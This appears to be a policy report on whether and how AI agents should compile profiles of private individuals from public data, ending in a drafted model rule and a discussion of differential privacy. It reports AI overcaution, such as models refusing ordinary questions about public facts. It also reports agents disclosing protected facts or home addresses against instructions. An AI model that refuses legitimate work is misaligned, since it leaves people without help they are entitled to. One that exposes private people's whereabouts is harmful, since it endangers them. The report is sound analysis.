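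People can sometimes opt out, but this is rarely effective. OpenAI accepts requests to keep verifiable personal data out of its models' answers, but Maya would have to make a similar request to every developer, and she has no reason to start until she learns that somebody is profiling her. Deleting the original posts may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues describe cases in which AI tools kept showing profiles, including phone numbers, after people had removed the posts.

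A developer's decision also applies to everyone who uses its agent. A county clerk suspicious of a visitor could stop one search, while a developer can stop or permit the same search millions of times by changing how it trains one model. This difference in scale is a good reason to expect more of developers than of the people being profiled. It also means that an overcautious model would turn away a great many people with good reasons to ask.

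Some disclosures can't be undone. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, and Maya can change a password, but once a stalker knows where she lives, her only remedy may be to move. Inaccurate answers also endanger whoever lives at the addresses they include. In Harrison Dupré's test of 33 names, seven answers included an address the person had left, and a dozen included somebody else's details, often those of a person with a similar name.

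In late 2025, Grok publicly posted what it said was the home address of the founder of Barstool Sports, a media company. Futurism pointed out that if the address was wrong, Grok had given a random address to seemingly millions of people.

### What refusing would cost

Many people who look someone up mean no harm, and some are trying to protect themselves. A tenant about to pay a deposit wants to know whether the landlord owns the flat and whether earlier tenants had to sue to get their deposits back. Answering those questions requires property and court records, but no information about the landlord's children. Someone checking a business partner also needs only a narrow set of facts.

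Journalists and scholars often need to combine public records about a person. A reporter might want to know whether a contractor is married to the official who awarded the contract. Neither person would welcome the question, and the reporter would need both the marriage record and the contract to answer it. Biographers combine records in much the same way to cover a whole life. A rule that treated aggregation as the warning sign would restrict this kind of work the most.

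Tracing relatives is harder to judge because it requires information about relationships and addresses, which people are most reluctant to share with strangers. An adopted woman may want to find her birth mother, who may not want a visit, and both may have good reasons. Some adoption registries put people in touch only if both have agreed. An agent that finds the mother and reports her address does so without her agreement.

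Victims of fraud may want to identify the culprit, and refusing to help them protects the criminal. But romance fraudsters commonly use stolen photographs of real people, so an agent that traced the photographs could send an angry victim to an innocent person's home. The agent would probably help the victim more by helping to organise the evidence for a bank or the police, although this does little good if neither acts on it.

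People also profile themselves to find out what strangers can learn. In Chen and colleagues' study, 80% of the volunteers supported this kind of audit. They were able to stop posting on the platforms that revealed the most and start separating accounts that an agent could link. A developer that refused every profile would deny people these audits, while impostors could still compile profiles with their own agents.

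OpenAI (2025) counted needless refusals as errors in its Model Spec. It wanted the model to give a user the contact details of the Toronto mayor's office, but not the mayor's personal number, and to list real estate agents in Plano, Texas, rather than decline out of concern for their privacy.

In the same document, the company accepted that models would sometimes provide information that a person could misuse, because withholding all of it would be impractical. The company would deal with misuse through its usage policies, which can lead to action against the user's account. That is reasonable for shoplifting, the company's example, but it works badly for home addresses, because a stalker would already have the address by the time anyone closed his account.

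Respect for the user's judgment doesn't settle the question either. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's position in the October 2026 version is that the model should warn users who are making a mistake but let them make it. That is easy to defend when the users bear the consequences, but most of the consequences of a profile fall on its subject.

### Would people get the profile anyway?

Refusing achieves little if the requester can get the same profile elsewhere. Data brokers sell ready-made profiles, private investigators compile them for a fee, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing their requests.

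An organised fraud group that expects to steal $100,000 won't give up because one chatbot declined, and these substitutes would serve it very well. Czybik and colleagues profiled thousands of university employees with small models on their own hardware, and the refusals by Google's research product didn't apply to developers who rented the same model.

An angry former partner with no technical skill has fewer choices because he can't build an agent. But he can buy an address from a broker, often for a few dollars or less, and Sherman notes that brokers rarely do serious checks on their customers. So even if an agent refuses to help, an unskilled stalker can easily get the address, which is the fact that can do the most harm.

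A broker's listing probably won't include the rest of the profile, such as when Maya trains or which meet she will attend next weekend. He would have to work these out from the club's pages, and he might give up or get them wrong. Refusal therefore makes the most difference when an unskilled requester wants a combination of facts that nobody sells.

In preferring ChatGPT's answer to Gemini's, Sherman assumes that an extra step matters even when a search engine leads to the same brokers. Whether it does depends on how many people stop at that step, and he has no data on that.

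Honest requesters can also go elsewhere. If a refused impostor can use a broker, so can a refused tenant, who then loses only some time and money. The effect of refusal therefore depends on which of them is more likely to give up. An impostor with a lot to gain will probably try several other services, while the tenant may just pay the deposit without checking further. As a defense against fraud, refusal could easily turn away a larger share of honest requesters than of dishonest ones.

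Someone acting on an impulse may be less persistent than the tenant. A man who wants to confront his former wife at midnight may have calmed down by morning, so even a short delay could protect her.

Whether an agent should refuse depends heavily on the harm that refusal would prevent, as an invented example shows. Suppose one request in a thousand for a private person's profile is malicious, and half of the malicious requesters give up when the agent refuses. In 2,000 requests, refusal would stop one malicious requester and turn away 1,998 honest people. If each honest person lost ten minutes, they would lose 333 hours in total. Preventing an attempted theft of $2,000, which might have failed anyway, would not justify that loss, but most people would think it justified if refusal kept a violent man from someone's home. Developers could estimate the real share of malicious requests from their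 own logs.

Refusal also favours people who can pay for the information elsewhere. A large letting company can buy a screening report on a tenant, while the tenant may have only a chatbot to help check the company.

### What small obstacles have done elsewhere

Evidence from other fields suggests that even weak obstacles can deter casual behaviour. In April 2020, WhatsApp began letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. Anyone could still copy and paste the text, but WhatsApp reported that the number of these messages fell by 70%, so most people evidently didn't bother. Someone who is idly curious about a colleague probably wouldn't bother either, so refusals would likely stop a good deal of casual profiling. They would probably be less effective against a man searching for a former partner, who cares much more than someone passing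 on a rumour.

Waiting periods for guns are a closer comparison, because they concern violence against other people. The economists Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that American laws delaying gun purchases by a few days reduced gun homicides by roughly 17%. Some attackers apparently don't follow through if they have to wait.

But those laws apply to every licensed dealer in a state, and they impose a delay of days. If one chatbot refuses, the user can open another within a minute, so a single developer's refusal is like a waiting period at only one of many nearby gun shops. The comparison would be closer if all the large developers refused, although people could still use the brokers.

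An impostor who can't compile a profile of Maya may be able to buy one from somebody who can, since criminals already sell stolen identity data to each other. The methamphetamine trade adapted in a similar way when American states restricted sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which people were using to make the drug. Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg found in 2014 that the restrictions had cut the number of home laboratories by about a third, but found no sign that people used less methamphetamine. Larger suppliers could get their ingredients elsewhere.

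### Other places to stop the harm

Others besides the agent's developer can intervene. Publishers and brokers can delete data at the source, voice-cloning services can require proof of consent, and recipients can check a request before acting on it. These controls stop different harms, as the table shows for Maya. Its entries are judgments, since nobody has tested the controls side by side.

| Control | Impostor phones her sister in a cloned voice | Impostor emails the bookkeeper | Stalker looks for her home |
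|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses to profile her | Helps a little; he needs a clip and a phone number | Helps a little; her role is on the club's website | Helps if he is unskilled or acting on impulse |
| Source deletes her data | Helps if the podcast comes down | Helps little, since the club needs a staff page | Helps if every copy goes |
| Voice-cloning service checks consent | Helps, unless he uses a service or model with no check | No effect | No effect |
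| Recipient calls her back on a known number | Stops most attempts | Stops most attempts | No effect |

Unlike refusal, deletion works against every requester, including one with an open-weight model, but complete deletion is difficult. In 2024, the American group Consumer Reports tested commercial services that remove people from people-search sites. After four months, the services had removed 117 of 332 listings for 28 volunteers, or 35%. Opting out by hand removed about 70%. California's new deletion system may remove more than either method, but it covers only registered brokers.

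Chen and colleagues also note that web archives and mirrored university pages often preserve earlier versions of a page after its owner has changed it. Owners could remove other data from the source without losing anything useful. The researchers examined 49 images that their agent had collected and found that seven still contained hidden data, such as the camera model and even the location.

A voice-cloning service can check consent with the right person by asking the owner of the voice to take part. The Turkish company behind *Alania-2* does this for its closest copies by having the owner read out a random sentence. But when Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning companies in 2025, it found that four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) had no meaningful technical barrier to cloning someone's voice without consent. Customers only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration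 that they had the right to clone the voice.

Better checks at those companies would probably stop many casual impostors. But as with refusals, people can switch to other tools, such as open voice models run at home. The checks also don't prevent impersonation by email.

The most effective control against fraud is for the recipient to verify the request. If Maya's bookkeeper calls her on a number he already has before paying a new supplier, it makes little difference how good the profile was, which model compiled it or whether the email came from her real account. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The question worked because the answer wasn't public, so compiling more public data wouldn't have helped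 the impostor.

These checks fail if the impostor has taken over Maya's phone number, or if the recipient is too frightened to stop and think. They also rely on habits that a small club may not have. Even so, requiring a phone call before paying a new account takes a few minutes, and it also protects against impostors whom AI developers never see.

Nobody can make such a check when a stalker goes to Maya's home. Of the controls in the table, only deletion and refusal help against him.

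### Refuse, limit or allow with conditions

The case for outright refusal is therefore much stronger for a private person's home address and whereabouts than for the profile as a whole. Sherman's position is close to this, since his demands concern home addresses and he doesn't ask chatbots to stop researching people. OpenAI draws a similar line. According to its system card for deep research, it has long trained its models to refuse to give a private person's home address, even one that is online. For deep research, it also added a blocklist and began monitoring for abuse.

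The brokers make such a refusal less useful, but it also does little harm, because a tenant's lawyer or a process server has other ways to find an address and the agent can still help with the rest of the case. Refusing every profile of a private individual would do far more harm and would add little to the protection a phone call gives against fraud. Google's research product behaved that way in Chen and colleagues' test. The researchers come closest to recommending this policy, since they proposed that developers instruct models to refuse such tasks, though the models almost never followed the instruction. They see it as one measure alongside changes by publishers.

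The argument about effort is a better case for limiting profiles than for refusing to compile them. Collecting public facts about a stranger was always possible, but it used to be slow, which gave people some protection. A developer that wants to restore some of that protection can have its agent leave out the most intrusive facts or supply fewer facts overall. OpenAI warns in its system card that scattered facts can add up to "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life.

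OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec includes an example of how a limit might work. A user who hopes to propose a business partnership asks for a list of everyone who works at a company, with their email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI considers it wrong for the agent either to refuse flatly or to start collecting the data. In the answer OpenAI considers right, the agent withholds the private details and suggests a way to approach the company. A limit like this would also suit the tenant, who could learn about the landlord's court cases without learning about the landlord's family, though it would suit an investigative reporter much less well.

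The argument about consent supports letting agents compile profiles on the condition that the subject agrees. If the objection to a profile is that Maya never agreed to it, her agreement removes the objection. OpenAI's usage policies make an exception for profiling that the subject has authorised, and Lin and colleagues likewise profiled only people who had agreed to take part.

Conditions on compiling a profile work best when the agent can verify them. A person who wants to audit her own exposure could prove who she is, and the developer could then give her a fuller profile than it would give anyone else. Her word alone isn't enough, because anyone can claim to be her. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec makes a similar point about political persuasion, where a user could get around a ban on targeting individuals by pretending to be the person he wants to manipulate.

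A requester's purpose is much harder to verify. A stalker can say he is a process server, and a reporter may be unwilling to tell an AI company whom she is investigating. Requiring a press card would exclude many freelancers and bloggers, and would give AI companies a record of who is investigating whom. A condition the agent can't check would mostly deter people who are unwilling to lie about meeting it.

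The remaining option is to allow profiles with no effective restriction, and xAI came close to this in practice. Grok flatly declined only once in Futurism's test. xAI hasn't publicly defended this. Its terms prohibit "violating a person's privacy", and it didn't respond to Futurism's request for comment. Harrison Dupré offers a defence: Grok was only sifting through existing databases that generally don't violate federal privacy laws. But people often don't know that those databases list them, and Grok made the listings easier to use by doing the searching and cross-checking.

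## How could a rule on compiling personal data be written?

One rule can combine refusals, limits and conditions if it specifies when an agent should use each. Nobody appears to have published a complete rule of this kind for profiles compiled from public data, so the model rule below was written for this report and draws on several published proposals. No developer has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

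### Published proposals

Researchers who test agents for privacy failures need precise rules, because each test must have a right answer. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated a "contract" for each task, using Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. For every protected fact, the contract records whom it is about, what type of fact it is and who must not receive it. It also lists facts the agent may share, which must be enough to complete the task. For example, an agent that updates a hiring manager on a job candidate should leave out a background check it comes across in the files.

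To keep the contracts realistic, the researchers had a language model judge each protected fact from the viewpoints of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They kept the fact only if the model judged sharing it to be wrong from all three. This avoids disputes about the right answer, but it also leaves out the contested cases that a rule on profiles has to settle. The contracts also specify who everyone is, whereas an agent asked about Maya Lind has only what the requester chooses to reveal.

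Legal scholars have proposed rules for whoever collects the data. Slobogin (2013), in *Making the Most of US v Jones in a Surveillance Society*, drafted a statute that would apply mosaic theory to the police. Its main principle is proportionality, meaning that a more intrusive search needs a stronger justification. The statute would cover both public and private records, whether an officer searches them by hand or by computer.

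In *Brokering Safety* (2026), Chinmayi Sharma, Thomas Kadri and Sam Adler propose a central registry for victims of abuse. A victim would register once, by sworn statement, and data brokers would have to check the registry and stop disclosing anything that identifies her. The ban would cover public records and facts about relatives, roommates and employers that could lead an abuser to her. Victims wouldn't need a police report, because many can't safely get one and a false registration doesn't affect anyone else's legal rights. A false registration could still frustrate other people. For example, a treasurer who had stolen from a club might register to hide from a reporter. The proposal allows for exceptions to prevent fraud and protect free speech.

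The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, prefers lighter rules. Its *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026) recommends regulating harmful outputs, such as revealing sensitive personal information, instead of restricting the public data that developers use for training. Developers that filter out sensitive data and respect websites' opt-out signals would get legal protection. Regulating outputs suits agents well, because an agent may have to open many pages to find one relevant fact. But a rule limited to information that is sensitive by itself would not cover a set of individually harmless facts that together let someone impersonate a person.

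### What should the rule measure?

The first problem Kerr raised for mosaic theory was choosing a standard. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, a response to Sharma, Kadri and Adler's article, suggests a good one for abuse victims. The test is whether someone can locate and target a person, even if no single fact about her is accurate or up to date. An agent can't observe this directly, so the rule should use factors that the agent can judge from the request and from what it has found.

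The number of facts is an obvious but poor basis for a rule, because the count depends on how finely someone divides them. Chen and colleagues' annotators, for example, disagreed mostly over questions such as whether "teaching at a computer science department" differs from "working in computer science". Facts also differ in how much harm they can do. One home address helps a stalker much more than a list of 50 publications.

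If a rule weights facts by their sensitivity, it should be based on the most sensitive fact in an answer, not the sum of the weights. If the agent added up the seven-point ratings from Chen and colleagues' survey, fifty publications at 3.1 each would score 155, and a home address only 6.9.

The rule should also cover facts that the agent infers. *Privacy by proxy*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a precedent in Colorado. A company there that infers someone's religion from a visit to a mosque must delete the inference within hours unless the person has explicitly consented.

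A rule could look for aggregation by counting the settings that an answer joins, such as work, family and sport. Looking only at the most sensitive fact would miss the harm that comes from combining facts. Fifty publications all belong to one setting, while Maya's role at the club and her sister's name come from two. A setting is a part of someone's life, and one website can reveal several, so counting websites would give the wrong number. Chen and colleagues' agent, for example, worked out the volunteer's commute and family home from one social media account.

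Sensitivity ratings also understate the importance of material that can be used to imitate someone. People in the survey rated physical appearance, including photographs and videos, at 5.1, well below contact details. The survey had no category for voice, though a few seconds of speech may be all an impostor still needs. The model rule therefore has a separate variable for imitation material, and three more for the subject's role, the requester's purpose and any consent.

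| Variable | What the agent has to judge | How it affects the response |
|---|---|---|
| Public role | Whether a fact concerns a role in which the subject answers to other people | The agent can share facts about the role and treats the rest as private |
| Sensitivity | The most sensitive fact in the answer, stated or inferred | The agent withholds certain kinds of fact |
| Settings joined | How many separate parts of the subject's life the answer connects | More settings require a clearer purpose |
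| Imitation material | Whether the answer supplies samples of voice, face or writing | Samples combined with a profile require consent |
| Stated purpose | What the requester wants the facts for | The purpose can narrow the answer but can't unlock withheld facts |
| Consent | Whether the subject has agreed, and how the agent knows | Verified consent lifts the limits she has agreed to lift |

### Choosing a response

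A rule that allows only one response would treat a worried parent and a stalker alike. The standing instruction that Chen and colleagues tested had this weakness. It listed sensitive subjects, such as health, routines and close relationships, and told the model to refuse any request that touched on them, explain why and offer a safe alternative.

The model rule has six responses: answer, answer only what the purpose needs, ask a question, withhold particular facts, slow down, and refuse. The agent would work through these steps in order:

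1. If several people fit the request, ask which one the requester means.
2. Refuse if the request shows an intention to deceive, track or frighten the subject, or if it would cross the firm line on imitation set out below.
3. Withhold a private person's home address, whereabouts and daily routine. Also withhold facts about health, money and family unless they bear directly on a public role. Verified consent lifts these limits.
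4. If the answer would join several settings and the reason isn't obvious, ask for the purpose.
5. If the requester keeps asking for more about the same private person, slow down.
6. Answer in full if the facts all concern a public role. Otherwise, answer only what the purpose needs.

The last step relies on what *Say Something Else* (2026) calls information sufficiency: the agent should satisfy the person asking while disclosing as little else as possible. The paper argues that fixed filters can't achieve this alone because the right amount of information depends on the situation. The model rule therefore has a short fixed list of facts to withhold and leaves the rest to the agent's judgment.

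These steps also answer Kerr's question about what makes a mosaic search reasonable. Kerr suggested that courts might require police to have stronger grounds as surveillance continued. Similarly, under the model rule, one fact about Maya's role needs no explanation, a profile that joins several settings needs a purpose, and her whereabouts need her consent.

Slobogin would relax the usual justification requirement when a threat is significant, imminent and specific. That exception would be dangerous in a rule for agents, because an impostor or a stalker can easily claim an emergency. Someone who believes Maya is in danger should call the police, who can find her address without help from an agent. The model rule therefore has no emergency exception.

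### A firm line on imitation

Most of the rule depends on judgment, but an agent must never combine a private person's profile with samples of their voice, face or writing without verified consent. People with ordinary reasons for looking someone up rarely need both. The agent could still cite the club's staff page, which happens to include Maya's photograph, but it wouldn't look for recordings of her, collect them or point them out.

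This is a weak barrier to an impostor who already has a profile, because he can search for the podcast himself, but it does prevent an agent from assembling a complete impersonation kit in one task. The restriction doesn't cover public figures, since their recordings are widely available and covering them would hinder biographers and satirists. Developers' existing bans on deceptive impersonation would still protect public figures.

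Parody usually passes this test because most of its targets are public figures. But suppose Maya's colleagues want a farewell video in which her cloned voice says she loves invoices and tells stories from her years at the club. Asking her permission would spoil the surprise, so the test would block a harmless joke. The colleagues could still get help with a song about her, or one of them could imitate her. That restriction seems acceptable because an agent can't distinguish the farewell video from preparation for fraud.

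A rule that requires consent to imitate a private person would ban memorial bots, which imitate someone who has died, unless that person had agreed in advance. A reasonable amendment would let the estate's legal representative consent, with proof of the death and of their authority. Relatives may still disagree about whether to make the bot, and the old messages used to train it contain the words of living people who never agreed. The consent should cover only private use by the family, because someone could still use a convincing imitation to deceive the dead person's pension provider.

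An AI agent authorised to write on someone's behalf needs almost all the data an impersonator would need. Maya might want an agent to answer club emails in her style, using her calendar and contacts. The rule allows this if she consents, but an email from her account isn't enough evidence of consent, because an intruder could have sent it. She could limit her consent to replies about swimming meets, exclude anything about payments, and withdraw her consent later.

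Publishing something doesn't count as consent. *mimeo* makes the same point about the experts its toolkit profiles. They neither wrote nor approved their profiles, and the toolkit has no process for them to review, correct or remove one. The firm line wouldn't cover experts with a public role, but a way to correct errors would be a sensible minimum for them.

### Which requests count together, and what follows a breach

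Kerr's grouping problem is easy to solve within a single task. The agent should consider everything it delivers together, including the work of any other agents it directs. The problem is harder over longer periods. Kerr asked whether a mosaic has a half-life. If police track a suspect for five days and then for three more a few years later, a court would have to decide whether to add the two periods together.

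A rule for agents should depend on how long each fact stays useful to an impostor. An agent could consider its earlier answers to the same account about the same person, ignoring any facts that are out of date. But the developer would have to keep a record of who asked about whom, which is itself sensitive. Requests made through other accounts or companies need different controls.

Kerr's last problem was the remedy. If an agent wrongly discloses Maya's address, the developer can at least delete its saved copy of the profile and fix the fault. If the disclosure puts her in danger and the developer has a contact address it can trust, it should also warn her. If a requester lied about his purpose, the developer can close his account.

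Sharma, Kadri and Adler propose that penalties for brokers increase with repeated violations and that victims be able to sue. Legislators could apply similar penalties to developers that repeatedly ignore their own rules, and give developers that follow their rules the legal protection that ITIF proposes.

People the agent wrongly refuses also need a remedy, such as an appeal to a human reviewer. Under the registry proposal, disputed data stays hidden until the broker proves that an exception applies. It would make sense to keep facts about a private person withheld during an appeal too, although a reporter on a deadline might lose the story while waiting.

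### Could an agent follow the rule?

A model may break a written rule. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), researchers instructed models not to identify the people described in 143 transcripts. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from 2025, still named someone in 135 cases when it had web search, though not always the right person.

Newer agents also disclose things they shouldn't. *AgentCIScope* tested 12 agents, which disclosed protected facts in between 32.5% and 94.4% of tasks. The researchers worded the tasks to make oversharing more likely, and the facts came from private work files, so these rates don't predict how agents would handle public data. The differences between kinds of fact are more informative, with agents disclosing credit card information 17.1% of the time on average and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. Agents would probably be much better at protecting Maya's home address than at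 noticing that an answer connects her work to her family.

Asking a model whether a disclosure is appropriate may not reveal what it will do. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research on the gap between models' judgments and their behaviour during realistic tasks.

Complicated rules are also hard for models to apply reliably. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading models and five models designed to enforce policies, and found all of them far from reliable at applying written rules. They performed worst when rules depended on each other or used newly defined concepts. The model rule has both features, because it gives "setting" a special meaning and its firm line depends on role and consent. Checking each rule separately improved results in the study, so a developer could run one check for withheld facts and another for imitation material.

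Some of these checks could run outside the model. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) treats models' failures to follow privacy instructions as a reason to move the decision out of the model. *AudAgent* (2025), a system that audits agents, includes a rule against collecting or disclosing social security numbers, and its experiments suggest that a model's training alone doesn't reliably protect those numbers. A similar rule would work well for home addresses, which software can recognise, but judging whether a landlord's court cases are relevant to a tenant still requires a model.

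### Six requests about Maya Lind

The table applies the model rule to six requests.

| Request | Decision | Reason | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks whether Maya is the club's treasurer and how to contact her | Answer with her role and club email address | Both facts concern her public role | Refusing because the question names a real person |
| A journalist asks about her part in the club's missing funds | Answer about her role, the accounts and published court judgments; withhold her address and unrelated family details | Members have a strong interest in how she handled their money | Leaving out a relative who is part of the story |
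| A prospective employer asks for everything about her | Answer only what the job requires, such as her qualifications and work history | The purpose is legitimate but doesn't justify a full profile | Including a guess about her health, or facts about another Maya Lind |
| An estranged ex-partner asks where she lives and when she trains | Refuse | The request would let him find her | Answering because he conceals who he is |
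| Maya asks what strangers can learn about her | Ask for proof of identity, then give a full profile | Her consent removes the main objection | Accepting an impostor, or rejecting Maya |
| Someone asks for clips of her voice and how she approves payments | Refuse | The answer would cross the firm line | Turning away a volunteer with an innocent reason |

The parent's request should be easy, because even an impostor would learn only what the club's own website says. But a cautious model may still wrongly refuse it. *ToolSmith* (2026), which describes a system for search agents, reports that GPT-5 declined some questions about real people, such as who appears in a photograph, even when the answer was a fact about a public figure that was widely available online. On some of the paper's tests, these refusals left GPT-5 with lower scores than much smaller models.

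The journalist may need to know about Maya's family if, for example, the club paid a company that belongs to her sister. The agent can look for such a connection by starting from the club's payments and checking who owns each supplier and whether any owner is related to a club officer. The sister would then appear in the answer only if the club had paid her company.

The employer's request shows why inferences matter. Race results show that Maya missed the spring meets, and an agent might guess she had been ill or pregnant. The employer has no right to either guess and could face a discrimination claim for acting on one. The agent could instead suggest a formal screening report. American law requires an employer to get the applicant's written permission before buying one, so Maya would know about the check.

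If Maya's ex-partner is honest about his reasons, the agent can easily refuse him. If he poses as a new member of her club and asks when the adults train, the agent will probably tell him, because the club publishes the times and the question doesn't mention Maya. The agent could check a registry of abuse victims and treat questions about her with extra care. But if it refused only when a person was on the registry, he could infer from a refusal that she had registered. Withholding every private person's address avoids this problem.

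Maya's own request depends on how she proves her identity. The agent can't verify her by asking for her birth date or her sister's name, since an impostor with a profile of her would know both. *Let My Data Go* (2026), a study of data brokers, reports that companies rejected every request for personal data from people who identified themselves only by an IP address. It also cites a study of people-search sites in which the process varied by requester, even at the same company. A developer could ask Maya to sign in to several of her accounts and complete a live check, though this would exclude some people and require her to give the developer more data.

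Her consent also doesn't cover other people. The agent can tell her that a relative's wedding post names her sister, but it shouldn't then profile the sister. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how models handle information that involves several people, and notes that an earlier benchmark included such cases without treating them separately.

The last request combines two things that may each be innocent on their own. A volunteer editing a club video might want the clips, and an auditor might want to know how the club approves payments. Each could ask again for the part they need and explain why. The refusal barely hinders the auditor, because the club is a better source for its payment rules than anything an agent could find online.

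### Hard cases

Maya is at most a minor public figure. The model rule treats only facts about a person's public role as public, which includes her handling of the club's money but not her holidays. A local councillor's votes and declared interests would also be public, but not the school their children attend. Appearing in a viral video doesn't give someone a public role, however many people watch it.

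This division can fail when private life provides evidence about public conduct. Suppose a reporter suspects that a planning officer took bribes and spent the money on a house. Under the rule, the agent would withhold the address but could still report what the house cost and when the officer bought it, which would be enough to compare the price with the officer's salary. If the reporter wanted to visit the house, she would have to get the address from property records herself.

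Agents can't verify most purposes, so the rule limits what people can get by lying about theirs. A man who pretends to be an employer would get Maya's work history, but he wouldn't get her address, whatever purpose he gave. The rule is unfair to honest people with a strong claim to withheld information, such as process servers, who would have to use official records or a tracing service.

When several people share a name, the agent should ask the requester for a distinguishing detail rather than list every Maya Lind it has found, with a town and an employer for each. Such a list would give him facts about several people he may never have heard of. If the agent still can't tell two people apart, it should leave out anything that might belong to the wrong one, especially an accusation. When Maya asks for her own profile, her consent covers only information about her, so the agent must check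 that each page is about her. Otherwise it may give her the home address of another Maya Lind.

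## Can limits on volume and checks across requests work?

The model rule covers everything an agent delivers in one task, but a requester can split a collection across several tasks that each look ordinary alone. A service can limit how many profiles each requester gets, or check new requests against earlier ones. Limits work well against people who collect profiles in bulk, but not against someone interested only in Maya. Checks across requests could catch that person, but they would raise many false alarms and require a log of past requests, which is itself sensitive.

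### What a service would have to remember

To notice when an account is gradually collecting facts about someone, the service has to record which account made each request, whom it was about, what kinds of fact the service returned, and when, but it doesn't need to keep the facts themselves. The hardest part is recognising when requests are about the same person, because a requester may write "Maya Lind" in one and "the club's treasurer" in another. The service misses the collection if it treats these as two people. It may also confuse two different Maya Linds and block someone who asked one harmless question about each.

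In tests, safeguards work better when they keep a record of earlier requests. *CAMP* (2026) examines the personal details that users reveal about themselves over a conversation. Checking each message separately let the whole accumulated profile through in all four of its test scenarios, while a running record caught the combination of details before it could identify the user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also found that keeping context across a user's queries consistently worked better than judging each query alone.

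Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, also measured the drawbacks of such defences. In their 119 scenarios, several agents each held one harmless table, such as customers' names or their purchases. Combining some tables revealed a secret, for example that a named man with no diagnosis was monitoring himself for heart trouble. Other combinations were harmless and useful, such as those that identified duplicate insurance claims.

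| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons about the question | As low as 31–39% | 64–76% |
| Each agent also infers what the questioner knows and wants | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents share their histories, and any one of them can block | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Sharing histories blocked nearly as many sensitive questions as inferring the questioner's aims, and it prevented fewer harmless tasks. However, a refusal kept the answer from the attacker because these agents held the only copies of the data. If an agent declines to read out a web page, the attacker can still read it online.

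### What statistical databases teach

Organisations that answer statistical questions about confidential records have faced this problem for decades. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of someone who asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both answers cover a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether X has the trait.

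One defence is query auditing, in which the database keeps a history of questions and refuses any whose answer would expose someone when combined with earlier answers. Dwork and Roth point out two difficulties. A refusal can reveal something, just as Maya's ex-partner could learn from one that she was on a registry of abuse victims. Checking the combinations can also take an impractical amount of computing, and if the database accepts a rich enough range of questions, there may be no procedure that can decide whether two of them are dangerous together. Agents accept questions in ordinary language, so a developer can't expect to catch every dangerous combination.

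Another defence is to make the answers less exact, but the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that this may achieve little. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their result. Suppose a database holds a yes-or-no secret about each of *n* people, and an attacker knows everything else about them. He asks how many people in various groups have a "yes", and each answer is wrong by at most α*n*. If he asks about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ questions, he can recover all but 4α*n* of the secrets. For example, if the answers are off by up to 5% of *n*, he can recover at least 80% of the secrets.

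He does this by choosing any list of secrets that fits all the answers. Such a list is wrong about at most 4α*n* people. If it were wrong about more, then more than 2α*n* of the errors would go in the same direction, such as a "no" for someone whose secret is "yes". He has asked about the group that contains exactly those people, and for that group the count from his list would differ from the true count by more than 2α*n*. But both counts must be within α*n* of the answer he received, so they can't differ by more than 2α*n*.

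Nobody could ask 2ⁿ questions of a large database, so Dinur and Nissim's second result matters more in practice. If the errors are well below √*n*, an attacker can reconstruct the data with only a number of random questions proportional to *n*. For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, so the errors would have to be well below 1% of the database. The US Census Bureau demonstrated in 2018 that reconstruction was a practical threat, and then adopted differential privacy, a stronger method, for data from the 2020 census.

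Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect any answer. The database adds random noise so that, for any two databases *x* and *x′* that differ in one person's record, and any output *y*,

P[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*x′*) = *y*]

*M* is the procedure that produces the answer, and ε is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, changing Maya's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

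Steinke (2022) proves in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that *k* independent analyses, each with a privacy loss of ε, have a combined loss of at most *k*ε. One person's data can change the probability of each answer by a factor of at most e^ε, and these factors multiply to e^(*k*ε). Ten analyses with a loss of 0.1 each therefore have a combined loss of at most 1, which allows the probability of a set of answers to change by a factor of about 2.7. Smith (2025) shows in *Advanced Composition* that under a slightly weaker definition of privacy, the loss grows only with the square root of *k*. Designers therefore set a privacy budget and decide how much of it each answer may use.

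*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) shows that without such a budget, repeated queries can let an attacker estimate private values more accurately. When a system added fresh noise to every answer, the attacker's error fell from 2.8% to 0.6% as the queries accumulated. The error stayed at about 2.9% when the system added noise once to the underlying values and reused the noisy values.

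### A budget without a guarantee

An agent service could keep a similar account for each subject, but it couldn't offer the same guarantee. Differential privacy relies on slightly wrong answers, which are still useful for population statistics. An agent can't add a little noise to the name of Maya's sister, and a deliberately wrong address could send a stalker to somebody else's home. The first exact answer would also use up any budget. It has no finite ε, because it is certain if the record contains one value and impossible if it contains another.

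The guarantee also covers only what the database's answers reveal. It is meaningful for a hospital because outsiders can't otherwise read the records. But an agent's developer doesn't control the club's staff page, and a requester who has used up his budget can open the page himself.

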